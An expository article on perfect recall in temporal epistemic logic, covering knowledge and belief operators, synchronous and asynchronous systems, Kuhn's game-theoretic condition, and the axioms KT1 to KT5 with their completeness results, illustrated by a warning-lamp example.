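# Perfect recall for agents with changing beliefs in temporal epistemic logic

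## Knowledge, belief and time in one formal language

Temporal epistemic logic is the branch of modal logic that deals with how an agent's knowledge and beliefs change over time. An agent can be a person, a player in a card game, a processor in a network or a single thread of a program. The logic's formulas combine operators for knowing and believing with operators for the past and the future, so one formula can express that an agent will know tomorrow something it does not know today. An agent has perfect recall if it never loses information it once had, including information about what it earlier knew or believed.

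Computer scientists did much of the formal work because they wanted to reason about machines that have access to only part of the system they belong to. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, credit Sato with the first formal propositional logic of knowledge and time, in 1977. Halpern and Fagin introduced the usual framework in 1989. The 1995 textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi covers it in more detail and is still the background reading in lecture notes such as *Runtime Verification* (2026). In *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) apply a logic of knowledge and time to diagnosis, where an observer sees only part of what a system does and has to work out whether some event occurred earlier.

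### Runs, points and local states

Time takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each time, an agent has a local state, which contains everything available to it then. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* gives the example of a poker player, whose local state might contain the player's own cards, the bets so far, and whatever the player has gathered about the other players' habits. A separate environment state contains everything relevant that is not in any agent's local state.

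A run is one complete course of events, specifying the environment's state and every agent's local state at every time. A system is a set of runs, one for each way things could go. A point (r, n) is a run r together with a time n. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. An agent's information set at a point is the set of points it considers possible there. For knowledge, these are all the points it cannot distinguish from that point.

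The running example is a warning lamp watched by two agents. The lamp flashes at time 1 in run r but not in run s, and it is dark at every other time in both runs. The clock agent's local state holds only the time and the current reading, while the logging agent's holds all its readings so far. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden (2013) define both kinds of agent in general form, under the names "clock" and "synchronous perfect recall".

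| Point | Clock agent's local state | Its information set | Logging agent's local state | Its information set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (r, 0) | 0, dark | (r, 0), (s, 0) | dark | (r, 0), (s, 0) |
| (s, 0) | 0, dark | (r, 0), (s, 0) | dark | (r, 0), (s, 0) |
| (r, 1) | 1, lit | (r, 1) | dark, lit | (r, 1) |
| (s, 1) | 1, dark | (s, 1) | dark, dark | (s, 1) |
| (r, 2) | 2, dark | (r, 2), (s, 2) | dark, lit, dark | (r, 2) |
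| (s, 2) | 2, dark | (r, 2), (s, 2) | dark, dark, dark | (s, 2) |

The agents differ only from time 2 on. By then the clock agent can no longer tell the two runs apart, although at time 1 it could.

### When a formula is true

The simplest formulas are propositions. The only one here is *lit*, which is true at a point if the lamp is lit there. Larger formulas use the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if, then), as well as seven operators. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

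| Formula | Reading | True at (r, n) when |
|---|---|---|
| Kφ | the agent knows that φ | φ is true at every point in its information set for knowledge |
| Bφ | the agent believes that φ | φ is true at every point in its information set for belief |
| Xφ | φ at the next moment | φ is true at (r, n+1) |
| Gφ | φ now and always later | φ is true at (r, m) for every m ≥ n |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at (r, m) for some m ≥ n, and φ is true at (r, k) whenever n ≤ k < m |
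| Yφ | φ at the previous moment | n > 0 and φ is true at (r, n−1) |
| Pφ | φ now or at some earlier time | φ is true at (r, m) for some m ≤ n |

The temporal operators stay on one run and move along it. K and B move across to other runs, and sometimes to other times.

Nothing comes before time 0, so under the condition above every formula of the form Yφ is false there. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Nemati and Dam, 2025) adopts the same condition. *Axioms for Logics of Knowledge and Past Time* (French, van der Meyden and Reynolds, 2005) starts instead from a weak "yesterday" operator, which gives a true formula at time 0 whatever it is applied to. Each operator can be defined from the other, and the weak "yesterday" of φ is ¬Y¬φ.

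The formula XK *lit* is true at (r, 0) because X moves the evaluation to (r, 1), where the lamp is lit and both agents have only (r, 1) in their information sets. KX *lit* is false at (r, 0) because it requires the lamp to be lit at the next moment in both runs, and it is not lit then in s. Each agent will therefore know at time 1 that the lamp is lit, but does not know at time 0 that it will be.

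The formula KY *lit* is true at (r, 2) for the logging agent and false there for the clock agent. Y *lit* is true at (r, 2) and false at (s, 2). The logging agent considers only (r, 2) possible, so it knows that the lamp was lit a moment ago. The clock agent also considers (s, 2) possible, so it does not know this.

### Knowledge that is never false, belief that may be

The standard logic of knowledge goes by the name S5. Besides ordinary propositional reasoning it has four axioms:

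- Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ) → Kψ: the agent knows what follows from what it knows (this axiom, confusingly, also bears the label K).
- Kφ → φ: whatever the agent knows is true.
- Kφ → KKφ: if it knows something, it knows that it does.
- ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ: if it does not know something, it knows that it does not.

It also has a rule for inferring Kφ from a proof of φ, so the agents are ideal reasoners who know every theorem.

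In the framework of runs and points, these axioms hold automatically. A point is indistinguishable from itself, so anything true throughout the information set is true at the actual point. Two indistinguishable points have the same information set, so the agent knows the same things at both, which yields the two introspection axioms.

Belief needs a weaker logic than knowledge. KD45 uses the operator B instead of K and keeps the axioms of distribution and introspection, but replaces the truth axiom with ¬B *false*, which requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent. Such an agent has full insight into its own beliefs but can be wrong about the world. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, note that the truth condition for B has the same form as the one for K. The two differ only in the information set, which always contains the actual point for knowledge but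 may omit it for belief.

Suppose both lamp agents assume that there is no flash unless their local states rule this out. At (r, 2) the clock agent's information set for knowledge contains (r, 2) and (s, 2), but its information set for belief contains only (s, 2). Then B¬P *lit* is true at (r, 2), which means that the agent believes the lamp has never been lit, even though it was lit one moment earlier and the agent saw it.

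Researchers disagree about how closely to link the two operators. Friedman and Halpern adopt two principles from Kraus and Lehmann, Kφ → Bφ (the agent believes what it knows) and Bφ → KBφ (it knows what it believes). They also report an objection by Voorbraak, who would replace Kφ → Bφ with Bφ → BKφ, so that an agent believes that it knows whatever it believes. The clock agent at (r, 2) violates Bφ → BKφ. It believes there was no flash, but at (s, 2), the only point it takes seriously, it still could not rule out run r, so it does not believe that it knows there was no flash. This seems the right description of an agent working from a default assumption, and Friedman and Halpern want beliefs of this kind, which the agent is aware it might have to withdraw.

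### Agents with and without a clock

A system is synchronous if every agent always knows what time it is. Formally, n = n′ whenever an agent cannot distinguish (r, n) from (r′, n′). The clock agent meets this condition because the time is part of its local state. The logging agent has no clock, but it also meets the condition because it can count its readings. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) makes this point about any agent with a complete record of its observations.

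In an asynchronous system, an agent may be unsure how much time has passed. For example, suppose a third observer of the lamp records a reading only when it changes. In run s, its record is always the single entry "dark". At (s, 2) it therefore considers every point of run s possible, as well as (r, 0). It knows that there has been no flash so far, because that is true at all these points. But it does not know G¬*lit*, that the lamp will stay dark, because for all it can tell the time is still 0 and a flash is coming. The clock agent and the logging agent both know G¬*lit* at (s, 2).

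Program threads are often in this position. In the model Nemati and Dam use, a thread's information set does not change while other threads take steps.

The lamp agents show that asynchrony is different from forgetting, though the two are easy to confuse. The observer that writes down only changes has lost track of time but keeps every change it has seen, while the clock agent always knows the time but forgets the flash. Halpern applies this distinction to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss, give her a drug that erases her memory of each waking, and ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Writers on the puzzle had mostly blamed the lost memory for their difficulties, but Halpern argues that the difficulties arise because the sleeper doesn't know what day it is.

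### Axioms, frame conditions and completeness

An agent's accessibility relation links each point to the points in the agent's information set. A frame consists of the points, their order in time and the accessibility relations. It does not specify which simple propositions are true at which points. An axiom is valid on a frame if it is true at every point, no matter which simple propositions are true where. An axiom corresponds to a frame condition if it is valid on exactly the frames that meet the condition.

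The truth axiom Kφ → φ, for example, corresponds to reflexivity, the condition that every point belongs to its own information set. If a frame is reflexive, the axiom holds, because whatever is true throughout a point's information set is true at the point itself. If some point is missing from its own information set, let a proposition p be true at exactly the members of that set. Then Kp is true at the point but p is false, so the axiom fails. The clock agent's beliefs give such a counterexample at (r, 2) when p is true only at (s, 2).

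Consistency of belief corresponds in the same way to seriality, the condition that no information set is empty. Positive introspection corresponds to transitivity, the condition that if point y is accessible from point x and z from y, then z is accessible from x. Negative introspection corresponds to the Euclidean condition, that if y and z are both accessible from x, then they are accessible from each other.

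An axiom system is sound for a class of models if everything it proves is valid in that class, and complete if it proves everything valid in that class. S5 is sound and complete for models whose accessibility relations are reflexive, transitive and Euclidean, or equivalently, are equivalence relations. KD45 is sound and complete for models whose accessibility relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean.

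Some conditions on systems cannot be expressed by axioms in a given language. Halpern and colleagues proved that the S5 axioms, together with the standard axioms for X and U, are complete for the class of all systems and also for the class of synchronous systems, in which agents know the time. The same formulas built from K, X, G and U are therefore valid in both classes, so no axiom in this language can express synchrony.

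French and colleagues show that past-time operators change this. Suppose an agent considers it possible that x is true now and has so far been true at exactly the even times. In a synchronous system, the present time must be even, and the agent knows it. So the agent knows that if another proposition y has been true at exactly the even times, y is true now. A single formula using K and the past-time operators can express this inference, and it is valid in synchronous systems but not in general. The choice of temporal operators therefore limits which properties of an agent's memory any axiom could capture.

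Some classes have no complete axiom system. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is the case for two or more agents with perfect recall when the language includes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### Keeping information while changing one's mind

Informally, an agent has perfect recall if its local state encodes everything that has happened so far from its own point of view. The logging agent has perfect recall, but the clock agent does not, because it can rule out run s at (r, 1) and no longer can at (r, 2).

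An agent with perfect recall can still lose knowledge. Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, observes that an agent loses some knowledge whenever it learns something. Let p be the proposition that the run contains a flash at some time, which is true throughout r and false throughout s. At (r, 0) the logging agent does not know p and knows that it does not, so K¬Kp is true. At (r, 1) it sees the flash and knows p, so K¬Kp is now false, even though the agent has forgotten nothing.

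Beliefs change even more easily. If the logging agent initially assumes that there will be no flash, it believes ¬p at (r, 0) and p at (r, 1), while its reading from time 0 stays in the log. Friedman and Halpern describe a larger example, in which an agent tests a circuit for faulty components, remembers every test and its result, and always believes that the number of faults is the smallest that would explain the results. When a new result contradicts every diagnosis the agent considered likely, it abandons them all but keeps its record of earlier tests and adds the new one.

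## What perfect recall requires of an agent's successive states

With perfect recall, an agent's local state encodes its whole past. Halpern and colleagues make this precise by comparing the states an agent goes through in different runs. The agent's local-state sequence at a point (r, n) is the list of its local states in run r from time 0 through time n, with consecutive repetitions removed. If its states at times 0 to 4 are a, a, b, a, a, its local-state sequence at time 4 is a, b, a. The agent has perfect recall in a system if, whenever it cannot distinguish (r, n) from (r′, n′), it has the same local-state sequence at both points.

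A local state meets this condition if the agent always reaches it through the same earlier states. Someone who knew the whole system could then work out those earlier states from the present one. The local state does not have to contain an explicit record of them.

An agent with perfect recall therefore never returns to a local state it has left. An agent that goes through a, a, b, a, a is in state a at times 0 and 4, so it cannot distinguish these two points. But with consecutive repeats dropped, its sequence of states is (a) at time 0 and (a, b, a) at time 4, so by time 4 it has forgotten that it was ever in state b. An agent that keeps noticing things must keep entering new states, so perfect recall generally requires unlimited states.

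Here are the sequences of the two lamp agents at time 2:

| Agent and run | Local state at time 2 | Local-state sequence at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock agent, r | 2, dark | (0, dark), (1, lit), (2, dark) |
| Clock agent, s | 2, dark | (0, dark), (1, dark), (2, dark) |
| Logging agent, r | dark, lit, dark | (dark), (dark, lit), (dark, lit, dark) |
| Logging agent, s | dark, dark, dark | (dark), (dark, dark), (dark, dark, dark) |

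The clock agent fails the test because it has the same local state in both rows, but the sequences differ in their middle entry. The logging agent passes, here and at every other time, because each of its earlier local states is an initial part of its present log, so two identical logs must have grown through the same stages.

### Why repetitions do not count

If the definition kept repetitions, two indistinguishable points would need sequences of the same length, so they would have to occur at the same time. Every agent with perfect recall would then know what time it is, which means perfect recall would include synchrony.

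Keeping repetitions would wrongly classify the observer that records only changes in the lamp as forgetful, although it has kept every change it saw. In run s its record is always "dark", so it cannot distinguish (s, 0) from (s, 2). With repetitions, however, its sequence would have one entry at the first point and three at the second. Halpern explains that repetitions are omitted because an agent that is unaware of time passing cannot distinguish three rounds in a state from one.

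Ignoring consecutive repetitions of a local state gives Sleeping Beauty perfect recall in Halpern's simplest model, despite the drug. In that model, her local state is b before the experiment, w whenever she is awake during it, and a afterwards. She goes through b, w, a if the coin lands heads and b, w, w, a if it lands tails, and the two sequences are the same without the repeated w. The model leaves out the time she spends asleep. Once it includes a sleeping state between the two wakings, she returns to w after leaving it, and perfect recall fails. Whether she has perfect recall therefore depends on what the modeller puts into the local states. The simple model fits a story with no drug, in which she merely doesn't notice time passing, equally well.

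### Four equivalent conditions

Halpern and colleagues show that four conditions are equivalent. Each concerns any two points (r, n) and (r′, n′) that the agent cannot distinguish.

- (a) The agent has the same local-state sequence at both points. This is the definition.
- (b) One can cut the history (r, 0), …, (r, n) and the history (r′, 0), …, (r′, n′) into the same number of consecutive blocks, so that the agent cannot distinguish any point in a block of one history from any point in the corresponding block of the other.
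- (c) If n > 0, then either the agent cannot distinguish (r, n−1) from (r′, n′), or there is a time l < n′ such that it cannot distinguish (r, n−1) from (r′, l), and cannot distinguish (r, n) from any point of r′ after l and up to n′.
- (d) For every time k ≤ n there is a time k′ ≤ n′ such that the agent cannot distinguish (r, k) from (r′, k′).

In another run q, the lamp flashes at time 2 instead of time 1. The observer that records only changes has the record "dark, lit, dark" at both (r, 3) and (q, 3).

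Condition (b) follows from (a) if each block is a stretch of time during which the local state stays the same. In run r the blocks are time 0, time 1, and times 2 and 3. In run q they are times 0 and 1, time 2, and time 3. The observer's record is "dark" throughout the first block of each run, "dark, lit" in the second and "dark, lit, dark" in the third.

To get from (b) to (c), we take one step back from the end of a history. If the earlier point is still in the last block, it matches the end of the other history. In run r, for example, (r, 2) matches (q, 3). Otherwise, the earlier point is in the block before and matches the last point of the corresponding block in the other history, where all later points belong to the last block. In run q, for example, (q, 2) matches (r, 1), and both (r, 2) and (r, 3) match (q, 3).

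Condition (d) follows from applying (c) repeatedly. Each step back from a matching pair gives another matching pair, and the time in r′ never increases, so after n − k steps there is a match for (r, k).

The implication from (d) to (a) is the surprising one, because (d) does not mention the order of events. Suppose the agent's states are a, b, c in one run and b, a, c in another. At time 2 the agent cannot distinguish the runs, and each of its earlier states in one run also occurs earlier in the other, so this pair of points satisfies (d). But (d) must hold for every indistinguishable pair, and it fails for time 1 of the first run and time 0 of the second. The agent is in state b at both points, but it has previously been in state a only in the first run.

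The general proof uses induction on n + n′. Halpern and colleagues leave it to the reader, but Witzel writes out a version. The induction hypothesis is that the sequences agree for all indistinguishable pairs of points with a smaller sum of times. By (d), the point (r, n−1) matches some point of r′ no later than n′. If it matches (r′, n′), the agent's state did not change between n−1 and n, and the hypothesis already gives the result. The same holds if (r′, n′−1) matches (r, n), which is also the only possibility when n = 0. Otherwise (r, n−1) matches a point of r′ before n′, and (r′, n′−1) matches a point of r before n. By the hypothesis, each of the sequences at (r, n−1) and (r′, n′−1) is then an initial part of the other, so they are equal. Adding the shared final state to both keeps them equal.

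Witzel sees two uses of memory at the two ends of this chain. An agent satisfying (a) can reject a history because it would have had other experiences in that history, while an agent satisfying (d) can reject one that it had already ruled out at an earlier stage. These abilities coincide for knowledge but differ for beliefs that can be false.

### The synchronous form

In a synchronous system, an agent has perfect recall if and only if any two runs it cannot distinguish at time n+1 were also indistinguishable to it at time n.

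Halpern derives this from the definition. An agent that always knows the time cannot be in the same local state at two different times, so there are no repetitions to omit, and its sequence at time n has exactly n+1 entries. If the sequences in two runs agree up to time n+1, the agent's states at time n are the same in both runs. Conversely, if the one-step condition holds, applying it repeatedly back to time 0 shows that the agent has the same local state in both runs at every earlier time.

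The clock agent can distinguish (r, 1) from (s, 1) but not (r, 2) from (s, 2). It breaks the condition only at this step, since it cannot distinguish the runs at time 3 but could not at time 2 either. Its local-state sequences, however, differ at time 2 and at every later time. The one-step form therefore shows when the agent forgot.

If the condition holds, the set of runs an agent considers possible can only shrink. Probabilists call such a family of ever finer information sets a filtration. As *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* puts it, the agent's local state at time m+1 must encode its local states at all times from 0 to m. According to the same paper, almost all models of systems in the security literature assume perfect recall, usually without mentioning it.

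The one-step form is too strict for agents without a clock. The observer that records only changes cannot distinguish (r, 3) from (q, 3), but one step earlier its records were "dark, lit, dark" in r and "dark, lit" in q, so it fails the one-step test even though it has forgotten nothing. Witzel rejects a published definition of perfect recall because it applies a one-step test even to asynchronous systems.

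### Knowledge that an agent may lose

Let p again be the proposition that the run contains a flash. When the logging agent learns p, it loses K¬Kp, its knowledge that it does not know p. It keeps its knowledge about the earlier moment, so at (r, 1) it knows that a moment ago it did not know p (KY¬Kp).

An agent can also lose knowledge because the world changes. The logging agent knows at (r, 1) that the lamp is lit, but no longer knows this at (r, 2), because the lamp is then dark.

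At time 2, by contrast, the clock agent stops knowing p although p is still true and the agent has learned nothing that could count against it. Condition (d) excludes this. Once an agent with perfect recall has ruled out a run, it never considers that run possible again, so it keeps its knowledge of any fact that, like p, is either true throughout a run or false throughout it.

Perfect recall doesn't require an agent to notice anything, either. An agent with the same local state at every point of the system satisfies the definition, because its local-state sequence always consists of that one state.

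### No learning

An agent that never notices anything also has a property that Halpern and colleagues call no learning. They define an agent's future local-state sequence at (r, n) as the list of its local states in r from time n onwards, without consecutive repetitions. The agent does not learn if it has the same future local-state sequence at any two points it cannot distinguish. If it considers a run possible now, it will continue to do so, because nothing will happen that lets it tell that run from the actual one.

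In a synchronous system this again reduces to a one-step condition, now in the other direction. If the agent cannot distinguish two runs at time n, it cannot distinguish them at time n+1. Both lamp agents violate this at time 0, because the flash at time 1 lets them distinguish r from s, so XK *lit* is true at (r, 0) and KX *lit* is false there. In a synchronous system, an agent that does not learn knows at the next moment only what it already knew would be true then.

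An agent can have either property without the other. The last agent in the table learns at time 0 whether there will be a flash and afterwards sees only a clock.

| What the agent's local state contains | Perfect recall | No learning |
|---|---|---|
| All readings so far (logging agent) | yes | no |
| The time and the current reading (clock agent) | no | no |
| Only the time | yes | yes |
| At time 0, the time and whether the lamp will flash; later, only the time | no | yes |

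Turning condition (d) towards the future gives too weak a definition of no learning. This version, which Halpern and Vardi used in the 1980s, says that if the agent cannot distinguish two points, each of its later states in one run also occurs later in the other. In an example adapted from Halpern and colleagues, the agent's states are a, b, c, b, c, … in one run and a, c, b, c, b, … in the other. States b and c keep recurring in both runs, so the future version of (d) holds. But the agent cannot distinguish the runs at time 0, and its future local-state sequences differ because its next state is b in one run and c in the other. The induction from (d) to (a) works for the past because every history has a beginning, whereas the future has no last moment from which a similar argument could start.

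The two definitions of no learning agree if the system is synchronous or the agent has perfect recall. Where they differ, Halpern and colleagues prefer the one based on sequences because Ladner and Reif introduced no learning for blindfold games, in which a player follows a fixed series of moves without seeing their effects. Such a player may be unsure about the timing of the moves, but not about their order.

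### Kuhn's condition and the name

The term "perfect recall" comes from game theory, where Harold Kuhn introduced it in 1953 as a condition on extensive games. An extensive game is a tree of positions, and a player's information set contains the positions that the player cannot tell apart when it is their turn. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, quote Kuhn's explanation that under this condition the rules let players remember what they knew and chose at each of their earlier moves.

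Kuhn's formal condition requires that if the game can reach an information set while a player follows some strategy, it can also reach every position in that set while the player follows the same strategy. Suppose a player chooses left or right, and later chooses again without remembering the first choice. The game lacks perfect recall because the strategy "always left" leads to the second information set but cannot lead to the position after an initial right.

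Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that several later definitions are equivalent to Kuhn's, even for infinite games. The simplest, by Perea, requires that the paths to any two positions in a player's information set contain the same choices by that player. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) requires every position in an information set to have the same sequence of information sets the player has visited and actions the player has taken. This sequence is close to a local-state sequence with the actions added.

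The definition based on local states and Kuhn's condition differ on whether an agent must remember its actions. Suppose the logging agent can press a switch that has no effect on the lamp, and its log contains only readings. It has perfect recall by the definition based on local states, because no local state ever contained the press. In a game where it moves again later, it would fail Kuhn's condition, because it could not tell whether it had pressed the switch. A modeller who wants the agent to satisfy both has to record its actions in its local state. The two frameworks also differ in that an agent has a local state at every point, while games usually give players information sets only at their own moves. Bonanno, in *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory*, extends information sets to all positions in order to study memory of past knowledge.

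Game theorists rely on perfect recall because it lets a player replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game, while a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each information set. Kuhn proved that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each position with the same probability (Foo and Schipper, 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*). The forgetful player above can toss a coin beforehand between "left both times" and "right both times", but no behaviour strategy has the same effect. If the player goes left with probability p at the first choice and q at the second, avoiding left-then-right requires p(1−q) = 0. Then either p = 0 and left-left never happens, or q = 1 and right-right never happens. A player who remembers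 the first choice can get the same effect as the coin toss by making that choice at random and then repeating it.

In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2021) object to Kuhn's phrase about what the rules of the game allow players to remember. They argue that rules can determine what players are told, but not what they remember, since memory belongs to the person. They therefore describe the flow of messages to a player separately from the player's ability to retain them. In a friendly chess game without notes, a player has to memorise the earlier moves, whereas an online platform displays the full list. A player with a perfect memory in the first game and a forgetful player in the second could end up with the same information sets. Like information sets, the local states of temporal epistemic logic combine the messages an agent receives with its ability to retain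 them. They contain whatever is available to the agent, so it makes no difference whether the logging agent keeps its log in its head or on paper.

In computer science, the condition was first called "no forgetting". Halpern and Vardi used that name in 1986, with condition (d) as the definition. The 1995 textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* calls it "perfect recall" and uses the definition with local-state sequences.

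## Axioms that use only future-time operators

Perfect recall is defined in terms of the states an agent has gone through, but most logics of knowledge and time have only future-time operators. In these logics, an axiom for perfect recall must relate what the agent knows now to what it will still know later. The early logics needed such an axiom. *Algorithmic Verification for Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden, 2003) lists five of these logics from 1977 to 1985, all of which assume perfect recall.

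### Knowing that something will always be true

The first candidate comes from Ladner and Reif, who discussed it in 1986. Halpern and colleagues call it KT1:

K G p → G K p

If an agent knows that p is true now and always will be, then it will always know p. Ladner and Reif stated this for branching time, where a moment can have several continuations. Their version was K A G p → A G K p, with A meaning "on every continuation". In a system with several agents, KT1 and the axioms that came after it apply to each agent's K separately.

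KT1 is valid under perfect recall because of condition (d). Suppose K G p is true at (r, n), and at some later point (r, m) the agent considers (r′, m′) possible. By (d), the agent cannot distinguish (r, n) from some point of r′ at or before time m′. G p is true at that point, so p is true at (r′, m′). This holds for every point the agent considers possible at (r, m), so the agent knows p at (r, m).

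The clock agent violates KT1 if p is again the proposition that the run contains a flash. K G p is true at (r, 1), but at (r, 2) the agent no longer knows p.

Every failure of perfect recall gives a counterexample of this kind. If (d) fails, there are matching points (r, m) and (r′, m′) and an earlier point (r, n) that matches no point in r′ up to time m′. Let p be true at exactly the points that match (r, n) and all later points on their runs. Then K G p is true at (r, n), but p is false at (r′, m′), so the agent does not know p at (r, m). KT1 is therefore valid on exactly the frames where the agent has perfect recall.

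S5, the standard temporal axioms and KT1 together do not prove every formula valid under perfect recall, so they are incomplete. Completeness was a natural conjecture. Halpern and colleagues report that it appeared in an early draft of the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* and that van der Meyden (1994) refuted it in *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall*.

A small example shows how an axiom can correspond to a condition and still be too weak. A monitor watches the display of a machine, and its local state contains only the current reading. There are three runs:

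| Run | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 and later | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | start | done | done | always intact |
| v | start | test | done | always intact |
| w | start | test | done | intact at times 0 and 1, damaged from time 2 |

The monitor does not have perfect recall. At (u, 1) it considers (w, 2) possible, although it would have seen "test" in run w and has not seen it in run u.

Let the only simple propositions be the three readings and *intact*. Then KT1 is true everywhere in this system, whatever formula φ replaces p. Suppose K G φ is true at some point.

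- If the display reads "start", then φ is true at every point of the system, because every run begins with "start".
- If it reads "done", then φ is true at every "done" point, and the display will not change again.
- If it reads "test", then φ is true at all "test" points and at the "done" points of v and w. That leaves the "done" points of u. But these satisfy exactly the same formulas as the "done" points of v, because the simple propositions, the future and the monitor's information set are all the same. So φ is true there too.

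Everything provable from S5, the temporal axioms and KT1 is therefore true throughout this system, even though the monitor forgets. KT1 would fail for the proposition that there has been a test, but no formula built from K, X and U expresses that proposition here. A complete axiom system needs an axiom that rules out the monitor without relying on such a proposition.

### Knowing what comes next

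The next axiom is KT2:

K X p → X K p

If an agent knows that p will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment it will know p. Bucheli (2015), in *Some Notes on Temporal Justification Logic*, studies a version in which each piece of knowledge comes with the evidence for it, and finds the principle plausible because agents keep their evidence from one moment to the next.

The clock agent also violates KT2, because it does not store its readings. With the same p, K X p is true at (r, 1) but X K p is false, since the agent has forgotten the flash by the next moment. The logging agent still knows p at that moment.

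KT2 is valid in synchronous systems with perfect recall. Suppose K X p is true at (r, n), and at (r, n+1) the agent considers (r′, n′) possible. By synchrony, n′ = n+1. By perfect recall, the agent could not distinguish the two runs one step earlier either, so X p is true at (r′, n), and therefore p is true at (r′, n+1).

Without synchrony the argument fails, because one step in the actual run may correspond to several steps, or none, in another. Take the observer that records only changes in the lamp, and let p be the proposition that the flash was exactly one moment ago. At (r, 1) the observer has just recorded the flash and knows that p will be true at the next moment. At (r, 2) its record becomes "dark, lit, dark" and never changes again. The observer cannot tell whether the flash was one moment ago or much earlier, so it does not know p. It violates KT2 even though it has forgotten nothing.

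KT2 is valid only on synchronous frames. It corresponds to the condition that if (r, n+1) matches (r′, n′), then (r′, n′) has a predecessor and (r, n) matches it. Suppose an agent could not distinguish a point at time 5 from a point at time 3. Applying the condition three times would mean that the agent also could not distinguish a point at time 2 from a point at time 0. This violates the condition, because the point at time 0 has no predecessor. Witzel objects to KT2 as a general axiom of perfect recall because it would imply that the mere ticking of the clock affects the agent's mental state.

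### The axiom with "until"

For systems that may be asynchronous, the axiom that works is KT3. It is easier to read with the abbreviation Lφ for ¬K¬φ, "the agent considers φ possible":

Kφ ∧ X(Kψ ∧ ¬Kχ) → L(Kφ U (Kψ U ¬χ))

Suppose the agent knows φ now and will know ψ but not χ at the next moment. Then, in some course of events that it now considers possible, it knows φ for a while, then knows ψ for a while, and then χ is false. Either period may have length zero.

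An agent can be unsure about χ at the next moment only if some history leads to a point where χ is false and the agent has gone through the same local states. In that history, the agent must pass directly from its present local state to its next one. The formulas φ and ψ stand for things it knows in these two states, and the nested "until" operators leave open how long it stays in each.

The soundness argument uses condition (c), although the published proof cites (d).

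1. Suppose the left side of KT3 is true at (r, n). The agent does not know χ at (r, n+1), so it considers possible some point (r′, n′) where χ is false.
2. Condition (c) leaves two cases. If (r, n) matches (r′, n′), the agent already considers that point possible at (r, n). Since χ is false there, Kφ U (Kψ U ¬χ) is true there without any waiting.
3. Otherwise (r, n) matches an earlier point (r′, l), so the agent knows φ there, and (r, n+1) matches every point of r′ after l and up to n′, so the agent knows ψ at all of these. Since χ is false at (r′, n′), the formula Kφ U (Kψ U ¬χ) is true at (r′, l), and the agent considers (r′, l) possible at (r, n).

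For example, suppose the observer that records only changes goes from (r, 1) to (r, 2), and at (r, 2) it considers (q, 5) possible. The lamp flashes at time 2 in run q. The points of q at times 3, 4 and 5 all match (r, 2), and (q, 2) matches (r, 1), so l is 2.

KT3 is false for the monitor at (u, 0) if φ is *start*, ψ is *done* and χ is *intact*. The left side is true because the monitor knows that the display reads "start", and at the next moment it will know that the display reads "done" but not that the machine is intact. The right side is false because it requires the monitor to consider possible a run that goes straight from "start" to "done" and ends in damage. Only w ends in damage, and in w the display reads "test" in between. Everything provable from KT1 is true in this system, so KT3 is not provable from KT1.

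In the other direction, Halpern and colleagues derive KT1 from KT3. They use three temporal axioms: X distributes over implication, X¬φ implies ¬Xφ, and φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)). They also need a form of induction that lets one infer α → Gβ from a proof of α → (β ∧ Xα).

1. Let φ and ψ both be a formula that is always true. Then KT3 reduces to X¬Kχ → ¬K G χ, because the two "until" operators now mean only that χ is false at some time from now on.
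2. The contrapositive is K G χ → X K χ.
3. Now let χ be G p. Since G G p is equivalent to G p, this gives K G p → X K G p. If the agent knows that p will always be true, it will still know this at the next moment.
4. K G p also implies K p, because G p covers the present.
5. By induction, with K G p as α and K p as β, it follows that K G p → G K p.

Step 1 discards the information about what the agent knows along the way, which is what exposes the monitor. Bucheli therefore labels KT1 "notquitepr", for "not quite perfect recall".

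KT2 also implies KT3. If the agent will not know χ at the next moment, then by the contrapositive of KT2 it now considers possible that χ will be false at that moment. If it knows φ now, it also knows that it knows φ. It therefore considers possible a course of events in which it knows φ now and χ is false one moment later, which makes the right side of KT3 true.

### Which axioms are complete for which systems

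Besides synchrony, Halpern and colleagues consider systems with a unique initial state, in which all runs start with the same states of the agents and the environment, so no agent can distinguish any two runs at time 0. They give two axioms for agents that do not learn. KT4, Kφ U Kψ → K(Kφ U Kψ), means that if the agent will know φ until it knows ψ, it already knows that this will happen. KT5, X Kφ → K Xφ, is the converse of KT2. Bucheli finds the counterpart of KT5 for evidence less plausible because it implies "some form of premonition".

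For languages with K, X and U but without common knowledge, the complete systems are as follows:

| Class of systems | Axioms needed besides S5 and the temporal axioms |
|---|---|
| All systems | none |
| Synchronous | none |
| Perfect recall | KT3 |
| Perfect recall, synchronous | KT2 |
| No learning | KT4 |
| No learning, synchronous | KT5 |
| Perfect recall and no learning | KT3 and KT4 |
| Perfect recall and no learning, synchronous | KT2 and KT5 |

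Requiring a unique initial state changes nothing in the first four rows. But when a unique initial state is combined with no learning for two or more agents, there is no complete axiom system unless time is synchronous. In the synchronous case, all agents always know the same things, and adding an axiom to that effect makes the axiom system complete.

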